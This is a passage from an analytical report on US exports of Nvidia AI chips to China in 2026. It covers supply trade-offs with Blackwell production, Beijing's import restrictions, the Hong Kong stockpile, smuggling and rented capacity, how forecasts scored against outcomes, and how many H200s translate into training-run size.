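| HBM | 75,000 | 1.7 |
| Wafers | 50,000 | 1.1 |
| TSMC's packaging lines | Possibly very few | Close to 0 |

The last row is low because Amkor, an American packaging company, was doing most of the packaging of H200s for China, according to IFP's industry sources. Amkor's spare capacity is unknown. If memory and wafers are both fully booked for Blackwells, memory still determines how many Blackwells are lost. Giving up 75,000 B200s frees the 600,000 memory stacks the H200s need, along with 150,000 dies, 50,000 more than they need.

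Nvidia could also buy additional capacity instead of moving its own. That might reduce production of Google's or Amazon's AI chips, or of Apple's phones, though making fewer phones would not reduce AI computing power. Americans would not bear the whole loss either, because only about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If the delayed B200s would have been distributed in the same proportion, American users would lose about 1.3 times as much computing power as China gains.

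Displacement affects the forecasts less than one might expect from the figure of 1.7. The 890,000 H200s that CNAS thought the cap allowed would have required only 190,000 new chips on top of Nvidia's stock. Making them would have delayed about 140,000 B200s, or 1.4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026. Filling orders for all 2 million H200s would have required 1.3 million new chips and delayed 975,000 B200s, or nearly 10% of that computing power. In IFP's December model, the American lead in chips made that year would then fall from 3.9:1 to about 3.4:1, mostly because of the chips China gains rather than those the United States loses.

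IFP's inelastic scenarios seem to assume that exports to China cause a one-for-one loss for other customers. That overstates the loss for H200s sold from stock and, while memory is the bottleneck, understates it for newly made ones. New production also uses memory whether or not Beijing lets the chips in, so while a new H200 waits in Hong Kong, other customers have lost that memory without any gain to China.

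### Was supply still short in late 2026?

TSMC's packaging capacity was still short, and if anything the shortage had grown. In July, TSMC's chief executive still described that capacity as extremely tight (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported that supply was tight for packaging and for TSMC's two most advanced technologies. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, TSMC was considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, and new equipment was taking as long as eight months to arrive.

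Memory was no easier to get. SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, said at the end of October that its output was in effect sold out through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Managers said on a call that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply (董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, 2026). Some customers were switching from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of eight to build more chips from the same amount of memory. They would have little reason to do that if processors were the main constraint, which supports IFP's choice of memory as the limiting input.

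A memory maker with an 80% operating margin told investors that it couldn't keep up with demand. It had an incentive to say so, but its customers acted as if they believed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and that the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors in November that demand far exceeded supply.

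The trade-off between H200s and B200s is becoming outdated, though. SK hynix (2026) expected HBM4, the next generation of memory, to become its main HBM product from the fourth quarter. The H200 can't use HBM4. SK hynix and Micron make the memory layers for both generations with the same manufacturing process, so H200s would still compete with Nvidia's newer chips for production capacity, but only after suppliers changed which memory they produced.

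Amkor is also less likely to have spare capacity in 2027 for the kind of packaging it did for H200s. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* cites a forecast by DIGITIMES's research arm that overflow orders from TSMC will raise demand for this packaging at Amkor and its Taiwanese competitor ASE to 5.5 times the 2026 level.

Supply is more elastic over several years. TSMC reportedly aims to more than double its packaging capacity in 2027, and large, steady Chinese orders would give suppliers another reason to expand. But supply was close to inelastic within 2026 and probably will be within 2027.

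### The argument over Huawei

Jensen Huang argues for exports on the grounds that some of Nvidia's sales in China replace sales by Chinese chipmakers. On an earnings call in 2025, he complained that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies and said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He repeated the argument in a statement to Congress in December 2026 and added that a ban on all sales would give Huawei an opening. He accepted, however, that national security required some limits.

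Exported chips could displace Chinese ones in two ways. Money that Chinese companies spend on Nvidia chips doesn't pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. And developers who use Nvidia chips write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to other chips.

Administration officials put the case more vaguely. In the remarks quoted by Financial Express, Kessler defended H200 sales in January by referring to strengthening the American technology ecosystem, but made no prediction about Huawei's sales.

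The counterargument is that Huawei would not lose sales in the short run, because it already sells every chip it can make. IFP added that Beijing would maintain demand for Chinese chips anyway, by requiring purchases of them and restricting foreign ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument in January. He wrote that China was determined to build its own chip industry, and that selling it chips would only give it a big boost during the many years that would take. Nvidia would profit from the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so neither company is neutral.

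The two sides are partly talking about different years. Huawei could sell every chip it makes in 2026 and still be weaker in 2029 if competition reduces its income now, for example by forcing it to lower prices. In September 2026 Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for its 950DT. Buyers had expected to pay about 190,000 yuan for an H200, which has about twice the processing performance. Huawei would have struggled to charge that much if H200s had been freely available, although part of that price reflects higher memory costs.

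Huawei's main limits in 2026 were memory and SMIC's capacity to make processors, so lower income would probably not slow it down much. Both depend on machines that China can't easily buy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial, according to The Korea Times.

### Beijing's restrictions and Chinese sales

Neither side predicted the events of 2026 very well. In December 2025 IFP expected Chinese companies to buy large numbers of H200s, partly because Beijing had placed no restrictions on the chip. In August 2026 Nvidia disclosed that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales despite the American licences. IFP correctly predicted that Beijing would protect demand for Chinese chips but underestimated how far it would go.

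Beijing's restrictions partly support Huang's argument and partly weaken it. If officials thought every imported H200 would simply add to China's computing power, they would have had less reason to keep it out. Their caution suggests they believed, as Huang does, that imports would take customers from Chinese companies, though they may also have been bargaining. But a plan to make China dependent on American chips can't work if China won't accept them. Washington could use that dependence only by threatening to cut off supplies, and it had already done so often enough to give Beijing a good reason to avoid becoming dependent.

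Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Nvidia says it once had 95%. Export controls gave Chinese companies a chance to gain market share, as Huang says. The figures don't show that selling better chips would have removed that chance, because in the second half of 2025 Beijing was also discouraging purchases of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell.

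Sales in 2026 are a better test of whether imports displace Huawei's chips. Few H200s reached China, so Huawei faced little competition from them. It raised its prices, and in October one of its chairmen said that supply was still far below demand. If Huawei couldn't meet demand, it could probably have sold just as many chips with more H200s on the market.

Displacement is more plausible for weaker chips. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has less than a quarter of the H20's memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. A company that could get H200s would have little reason to choose it. But Epoch AI assumes that companies other than Huawei make only a fifth of China's AI computing power, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If 890,000 H200s had replaced all of those chips, China would still have gained 690,000 H100-equivalents.

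Huang's point about developers is harder to dismiss. China had to withdraw its demands that companies use domestic chips for training because those chips weren't good enough. Tom's Hardware expects real competition to come first in inference, and notes that Baidu's chip unit already has software that runs CUDA programs on its own chips. Each year without Nvidia gives developers more time to adapt, though the split between Huawei's and Baidu's software could slow them down. This could affect how many chips China makes by 2030, which is beyond the period these forecasts cover, but it doesn't change how much computing power an H200 adds in the year it arrives.

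### Smuggled and rented chips

A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally may stop buying smuggled chips or cancel a contract with a data centre in Malaysia. China's net gain in computing power would then be smaller than the amount shipped.

IFP's B30A scenarios, unlike its H200 scenarios, assume that smuggling would stop if China could buy the exported chip. In the conservative B30A scenario, China buys 1.13 million B300-equivalents but loses the 276,000 it would have smuggled, so its net gain is about 850,000, a quarter less than the shipment. H200 exports would probably displace some smuggling too, since grey-market sellers were also offering H200-class servers.

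Grunewald's assumption of a fixed smuggling share has the opposite problem, because it makes smuggling rise with legal imports. The events of 2026 don't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But so few H200s had entered China legally that his testimony doesn't show what smugglers would do if buyers had a real legal alternative.

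There is better evidence that companies switch between buying and renting. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that as demand for the best chips collapsed in China under the controls, it rose in neighbouring countries whose data centres served Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were often among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Some of the chips they imported probably ended up in China itself. None of the forecasters measured how much renting would fall if Chinese companies could buy more chips at home.

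Suppose, for illustration, that China imports a million H200s, its companies give up a quarter of the million or so H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent, and smuggling falls to half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. China would lose about 260,000 rented and 240,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, leaving a net gain of about 500,000, half of the shipment. But computing power was scarce everywhere in 2026, so Chinese companies might well have kept all their rented and smuggled chips and used the H200s as well, for a net gain close to a million.

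When Chinese companies buy H200s to replace chips they rent, the purchases can add little to the computing power they use. They can still greatly increase the computing power those companies would keep in a dispute, because chips in a Chinese data centre are hard to take back.

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips. It requires a licence for advanced chips that go to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to use through a Japanese provider are about fifty times that limit. The rule also covers chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve Chinese companies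 on this scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless an American company is the user. BIS maintains that its rules have prohibited supplying chips for such rentals since 2023, though many of the companies involved probably did not read them that way.

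The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter before the rule. Some of the lost revenue would come from customers with no connection to China, so the Jefferies estimate doesn't measure how much computing power Chinese customers rent. Kress, however, expected no effect on Nvidia's revenue because so many other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the chips in those Southeast Asian data centres would also otherwise have gone to other customers.

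The rule changes how much a later H200 sale would add. If companies lose rented Blackwells and Beijing then admits H200s, the H200s would partly make up for the loss, and China's total computing power might hardly rise above its 2026 level. But the total would have fallen without the sale, so nearly the whole shipment would count as a net gain.

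## What reached China in 2026

Few H200s entered mainland China in 2026, so it hardly mattered whether they would displace other chips. According to a House committee, the US government approved exports of nearly 900,000 AI chips over six months, and about 600,000 H200s reached Hong Kong. Probably between 30,000 and 120,000 H200s reached the mainland.

### From licence to delivery

In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese clients to expect 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from existing stock by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But Beijing had not approved any purchases, and one source said the whole plan depended on that approval. China's industry ministry and its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), had already asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted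 and how they would use them. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that the companies understood that limits might follow.

By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Beijing was still keeping the chips out. The Information reported that Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. It said approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference.

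The first H200s arrived in August, six months later than Nvidia had planned. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received them under such licences. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. James put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, compared with the 75,000 reported in May. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, from Tom's Hardware, reported that the chips kept outside the mainland were to stay in Hong Kong, but the city could not power them. If 75,000 H200s need roughly 100 megawatts, 600,000 would need about 800 megawatts.

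On 6 November Reuters reported the Hong Kong stockpile, citing two people familiar with the matter. One source said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Other sources described small quantities arriving through intermediaries but gave no number. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

Eleven days later, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

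Beijing's refusal to accept the chips is the simplest explanation for the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more to a city where 600,000 were already waiting. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA. American politics may also have contributed. Washington had issued its rule on rented chips the day before Kress spoke, and Jensen Huang, the main advocate of sales to China, had resigned the previous week. Nvidia also announced a new board committee on national security and export controls that day, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

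Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the following quarter. The count of licensed H200s for 2026 is therefore probably close to final, unless Beijing releases the chips in Hong Kong.

### Two figures that do not reconcile

The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. At the reported asking price for an H200, it would have paid for

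*$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips*

Sales in the previous quarter add little. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* put Hopper shipments to China at less than 1% of the company's $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, which is under $0.9 billion, or at most 33,000 H200s. The two quarters together account for no more than about 122,000 chips, fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, which would have brought in $16.2 billion.

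A lower price would not explain the gap. IFP's industry sources said that some customers paid as little as $17,000 for an H200. At that price, the two quarters' revenue would cover at most 194,000 chips, and covering 600,000 would require a price of about $5,500. Financial Express points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, so H200 revenue may have been even smaller.

Nvidia had most likely not yet recorded the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, either because it still owned them or because the sale depended on Chinese import approval. At the company's average gross margin of 75%, an H200 priced at $27,000 costs about $6,750 to make, so 600,000 would be worth about $4 billion at cost. Nvidia's inventory of $31.6 billion at the end of July could have included them. At the end of 2025 it also had about 600,000 ordinary H200s in stock, besides 100,000 joined to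 an Nvidia processor, though the matching number may be a coincidence.

Nvidia might instead have sold some of the chips to distributors or server makers outside China and recorded the revenue there, or Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Kress's reported remarks do not show which explanation is correct, and these revenue figures do not match the chip count.

If Chinese companies own the chips, Beijing could add a third to the computing power inside China just by letting them in. If Nvidia owns them, the November halt may apply to them too.

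### Two scores for each forecast

American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a forecast of exports can reasonably count the chips there. A forecast of usable computing power should leave them out while they are in storage. The table therefore scores each H200 figure twice.

The first count, about 650,000 chips, is the Hong Kong stockpile plus a rough allowance for mainland deliveries. The second ranges from 30,000, if three internet companies received 10,000 each, to 120,000, if all of Nvidia's licensed Hopper revenue in the two quarters came from H200s that entered the mainland. Neither count includes the unknown number that arrived through intermediaries.

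| Forecast or scenario for 2026 | H200s | Counting Hong Kong | Mainland only |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's assumption | 3 million | 4.6 times too high | 25–100 times too high |
| IFP, conservative scenario | 2 million | 3.1 times too high | 17–67 times too high |
| UBS | 0.7–1.5 million | 1.1–2.3 times too high | 6–50 times too high |
| Wells Fargo | 0.9–1.1 million | 1.4–1.7 times too high | 8–37 times too high |
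| Grunewald, central estimate | 870,000 | 1.3 times too high | 7–29 times too high |
| Lowest analyst estimates | 74,000 | 9 times too low | Within the range |

The first two rows need some allowance, because McGuire and IFP were working out what large sales would do, not predicting them.

The lowest analyst estimates of revenue, around $2 billion a year, were also the closest. Nvidia (2026) was similarly cautious in February, when it assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the coming quarter, and it made the same assumption in May and August. Only the August assumption was far off, as revenue in the quarter it covered was $2.4 billion. But companies have good reason to leave uncertain sales out of their guidance, so these assumptions are weak evidence that Nvidia's managers foresaw the outcome.

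The estimates of the volume cap ranged from about 790,000 to 1 million chips. They look much better as forecasts of American policy, since the US government approved nearly 900,000.

If Hong Kong is included, legal imports were in roughly the lowest sixth of Grunewald's probability distribution. They were close to the near-zero scenario, which he gave a 10% chance, if only the mainland is counted. He was too confident in both cases, though one year is too little evidence to tell whether he usually is.

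His total held up better than its parts. The table uses B300-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP).

| Route | Grunewald | Mainland only | Counting Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 230,000 | 8,000–32,000 | 170,000 |
| Huawei chips | 42,000 | 190,000–230,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 20,000 | 20,000–127,000 | 20,000–127,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 220,000–390,000 | 380,000–530,000 |

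Both totals are inside his 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000, and the central estimate of the mainland total is close to his figure of 320,000. But this is because two large errors cancelled out. China got far fewer H200s than he expected, and Huawei made about five times as much computing power as he expected. His headline number was therefore useful on its own, but the forecast would have misled anyone who used it to judge how much the H200 decision mattered that year.

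The Huawei figures are still partly a forecast, but shipments in the first half of the year support them. Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped from January to June, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. To reach 1.2 million to 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 630,000 to 930,000 in the second half.

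The smuggling row is the least certain. Its lower end is Grunewald's estimate, and its upper end is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, because there is no comparable count for 2026. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. This is consistent with smuggling, but Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad.

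In IFP's December model, 650,000 H200s would cut the American lead in chips made in 2026 from 9.8:1 to 6.6:1. With only the chips on the mainland, it would still be between 9.0:1 and 9.6:1. (Both results use 8-bit speed and leave IFP's other inputs unchanged.)

### What the forecasters missed

Most forecasters predicted fairly well what Washington would permit and what Chinese companies would buy, but they underestimated the chance that the Chinese government would keep out chips those companies wanted.

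In August 2025, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if geopolitical issues were resolved, according to Fortune (2025). H20 sales were about $50 million, or one-fortieth to one-hundredth of the estimate, according to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call. The H200 figures differed from McGuire's assumption by a similar factor.

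The other warning came from the RTX 6000D, a reduced-performance card that Nvidia made for China. In summer 2025, JPMorgan expected Nvidia to produce 1.5 million of them in the second half of the year, and Morgan Stanley expected 2 million, according to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Latest AI Chip For China Finds Few Takers*. Large Chinese companies held back because they thought the card was too expensive for its performance. In September, the Chinese government ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their purchases, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

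Forecasters had a reason to discount Beijing's rejection of the H20 and the RTX 6000D. Both chips were far weaker than the H200, so Beijing might reject them and still want the H200. It did make an exception for training, the work at which Chinese chips were weakest, but the exception covered fewer than 200,000 chips, a tenth of what companies had ordered.

Jefferies, CNAS and Grunewald did raise the possibility, while IFP and McGuire mentioned Chinese resistance but expected it to fade. Phillips-Robins came closest to describing what Beijing adopted. He described a policy under which companies would have to keep buying from Huawei and use foreign chips only to fill the remaining gap, but he gave no figure for it.

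Roughly speaking, the Chinese government admitted a limited number of the chips for specific uses. Separate estimates for Beijing admitting the chips and refusing them would still have left out this middle case.

### Nvidia cards outside the forecasts

According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier but still more than Huawei. H200s can account for only a small part of these, because the first reported deliveries came in August. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included smuggled Blackwells.

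Many were probably cards like the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia could sell in China without an American licence. At about $7,000 each, 678,000 of them would have cost $4.7 billion. Nvidia's edge-computing business, which includes workstations, had revenue of $13.6 billion in the two quarters to July, and the company attributed its latest growth partly to strong sales of Blackwell workstations. If Nvidia records the cards there, they would account for about a third of that revenue, which is possible but a large share for one type of card in one country.

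None of the main forecasts had a separate category for such cards. Chinese companies now want far more of a newer model, the RTX Pro 5500. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, for a total of over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese orders total more than 6 million.

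Deliveries will be much smaller than orders. Nvidia planned to provide early samples in December 2026, and commercial shipments were not due to begin until the first quarter of 2027. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they had requested, which would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards if it applied to all Chinese orders. Another said Nvidia could make at most 3 million cards for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia expected to use much of its TSMC capacity for its new Rubin chips.

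The order total is also a poor measure of demand, because a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. The three companies' orders exceed the $20 billion to $25 billion a year that all Chinese companies had been spending on Nvidia products. Tansun Technology, a smaller buyer, disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 cards but warned that shortages and export controls could delay or reduce its deliveries.

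### How much computing power the cards would add

The RTX Pro 5500 has 84 gigabytes of memory and as many general-purpose processing cores as the RTX 5090, Nvidia's flagship gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. The United States bans exports of the RTX 5090 to China, so Nvidia must have slowed the new card in some way other than removing cores. It has not published the card's speed in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, but the export rules cap it.

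For cards that companies do not design or market for data centres, the American performance control begins at a TPP of 4,800. Dividing by 8 bits gives a maximum of 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100:

*600 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.30 H100-equivalents*

Comparing memory bandwidth gives a somewhat higher figure. Product specifications that Reuters saw describe the RTX Pro 5500's performance as similar to that of the RTX 6000D, which has a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under a US limit of 1,400. If the RTX Pro 5500 has the same bandwidth, it is equivalent to about 0.41 of an H100 by this measure.

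| RTX Pro 5500 cards | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, at most | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million (ordered by three companies) | 910,000 | 1.2 million |
| 6 million (all Chinese orders) | 1.8 million | 2.5 million |
| 300,000–600,000 (possible deliveries) | 90,000–180,000 | 120,000–250,000 |

If Nvidia filled every order, the cards could match all the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. The deliveries Nvidia has indicated would add at most a tenth of that, which could still be more than the H200s added on the mainland in 2026. The older cards may already have added more than the H200s did. If all 678,000 chips in IDC's count were RTX 6000Ds with the same 8-bit speed, they would equal up to 205,000 H100s.

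At $11,400, the RTX Pro 5500 costs at least $37,600 per H100-equivalent, almost 40% more than an H200 at Nvidia's asking price. It is still much cheaper than an H200 on China's unofficial market, which helps explain why demand has changed since buyers turned down the RTX 6000D. Buyers were hoping for better chips at the time and are less hopeful now.

Chinese companies want the cards mainly for inference, and the cards suit that work if the model is fairly small. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit form, so it fits on one card and leaves 14 gigabytes for users' data. At the card's likely memory bandwidth, it could generate about 20 tokens per second for one user, compared with a limit of nearly 70 on an H200. A 4-bit version would roughly double both speeds, and a card can serve several users at once by using each read of the model from memory for all of them.

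Larger models are harder to run. One with 600 billion parameters stored in 8-bit form would need at least eight cards, which would have to exchange data for every token. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 5500 for professional workstations, not large clusters, so the exchange would probably take up much of the running time. Training a leading model would be harder still. Matching the theoretical speed of 100,000 H100s would take at least 330,000 cards, and a cluster of that size would lose much of that speed to communication. Companies could more realistically use the cards to train small models or adapt existing ones.

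Beijing could also refuse the cards, as it did in 2025 when it ordered companies to cancel purchases of the RTX 6000D just after Nvidia began shipping it. An Nvidia spokesperson, commenting on the new orders, complained about both China's limits on American imports and Washington's export controls.

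## From computing power to model capability

A company can use a new chip to serve users, test ideas or train a model, but only testing and training improve its models. The improvement depends on how many chips the company can run together, how well they run and how good its training methods are. The arithmetic for a single training run is fairly reliable, but each later step is less certain.

### The size of a training run

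Researchers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

*operations = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds*

An H200 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them running for 90 days would perform

*100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶*

operations, or a 3 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand H200s would perform a tenth of that. With utilisation of 30% or 50%, the larger cluster's total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶ or 3.8 × 10²⁶. Training in 8-bit numbers would double it, at the same utilisation. A company can also train for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times.

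The table compares some well-known models using Epoch AI's estimates of their training. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Model | Operations, in units of 10²⁴ | H200s needed for 90 days | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 500 | 163,000 | 147.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | 350 | 114,000 | 138.7 |
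| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 66 | 21,000 | 150.0 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | 21 | 6,800 | 125.8 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba, September 2025) | 15 | 4,900 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, November 2025) | 4.2 | 1,400 | 145.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4.0 | 1,300 | 139.3 |

Epoch AI labels its training compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. Even so, the Chinese training runs were small enough that a modest delivery of H200s would matter. Several large Chinese internet companies reportedly received about 10,000 each in 2026. In 90 days, 10,000 H200s could perform twice as many operations as Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max. They could match GPT-5's total in a little over six months.

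Leading American training runs are probably now much larger than Grok 4's, which was still the largest known as of July 2026. Epoch AI had no estimate at that point for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a leading run in mid-2026 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 90 days on more than 800,000 H200s.

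### From a national total to one company's cluster

The AI chips in China at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. In 90 days, they could perform enough operations for eleven training runs the size of Grok 4's, but no Chinese company controls more than a fraction of them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry.

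Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, considered the 400,000 Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly aimed to make in 2025. In theory, these could perform about 10²⁸ operations in a year, twenty times as many as Grok 4 required. Blablová and Rahman still thought them too few for leading models, because dozens of developers would share the chips, many would serve users, and large Huawei clusters had achieved low utilisation.

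A hypothetical example shows how little of the total each developer might get. Suppose half of the chips serve users, and twenty developers equally share the other half, which runs at 30% utilisation. Each developer would get 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations for the year, slightly more than was used to train GPT-5, and that would have to cover all its experiments too.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that AI laboratories, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. A company with 75,000 H200s, the American limit for each buyer, might use half to serve users and the other half for research and one 90-day training run. That run would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice GPT-5's total but less than a quarter of Grok 4's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five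 leading American developers divide their chips among these uses, but forecasters have much less information about Chinese companies.

### Clusters, software and electricity

For the largest training runs, a company needs most of its chips at one site or a few closely connected sites. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in November 2026. Blablová and Rahman report that the training runs Huawei had disclosed by mid-2025 used several thousand of its own chips, while leading American developers used hundreds of thousands of chips. They also found that the network in Huawei's 384-chip system had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's NVLink.

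Huawei's error-prone software makes training on its chips harder too. Its CANN platform came out twelve years after Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their training programs onto its chips. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. An imported H200 probably adds more to model training than Huawei chips with the same total speed on paper, because Chinese developers can run their existing programs on it.

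Electricity matters less in mainland China. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 280,000 H200s would need about 350 megawatts, excluding cooling. The Ascend 910C uses about twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's B200, according to the specifications Blablová and Rahman list. But energy accounts for only about a tenth of the cost of a typical cluster, so doubling the energy cost would raise the total by roughly 10%.

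Hong Kong's data centres, however, have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, according to Spheron, a computing vendor. That is less power than the H200s waiting there would need.

### Three claims about what the chips could do

The table applies the 90-day calculation to the chip counts in the best-known claims about Chinese capabilities, and to two other quantities for comparison. The calculation assumes that every chip is used for training at 40% utilisation.

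| Chips | Operations in 90 days | Runs the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000–120,000 H200s (probably on the mainland in 2026) | 0.9–3.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.2–0.7 |
| 75,000 H200s (limit for each buyer) | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| 280,000 H200s (IAPS) | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |
| 890,000 H200s (CNAS) | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 |
| 320,000 B300s (Grunewald) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 5 |

IAPS equated 280,000 H200s with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as of March 2026. It also wrote that if DeepSeek received every chip the volume cap allowed, its computing power would approach that of the individual data centres American companies planned for 2026. Both comparisons assume an extreme concentration of chips. Even 280,000 is about fourteen times what DeepSeek had according to the leaked investor transcript. Matching Colossus 2 would not necessarily mean matching the best American models. Grok 4 had the largest known training run,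 yet it scores below GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with far fewer operations.

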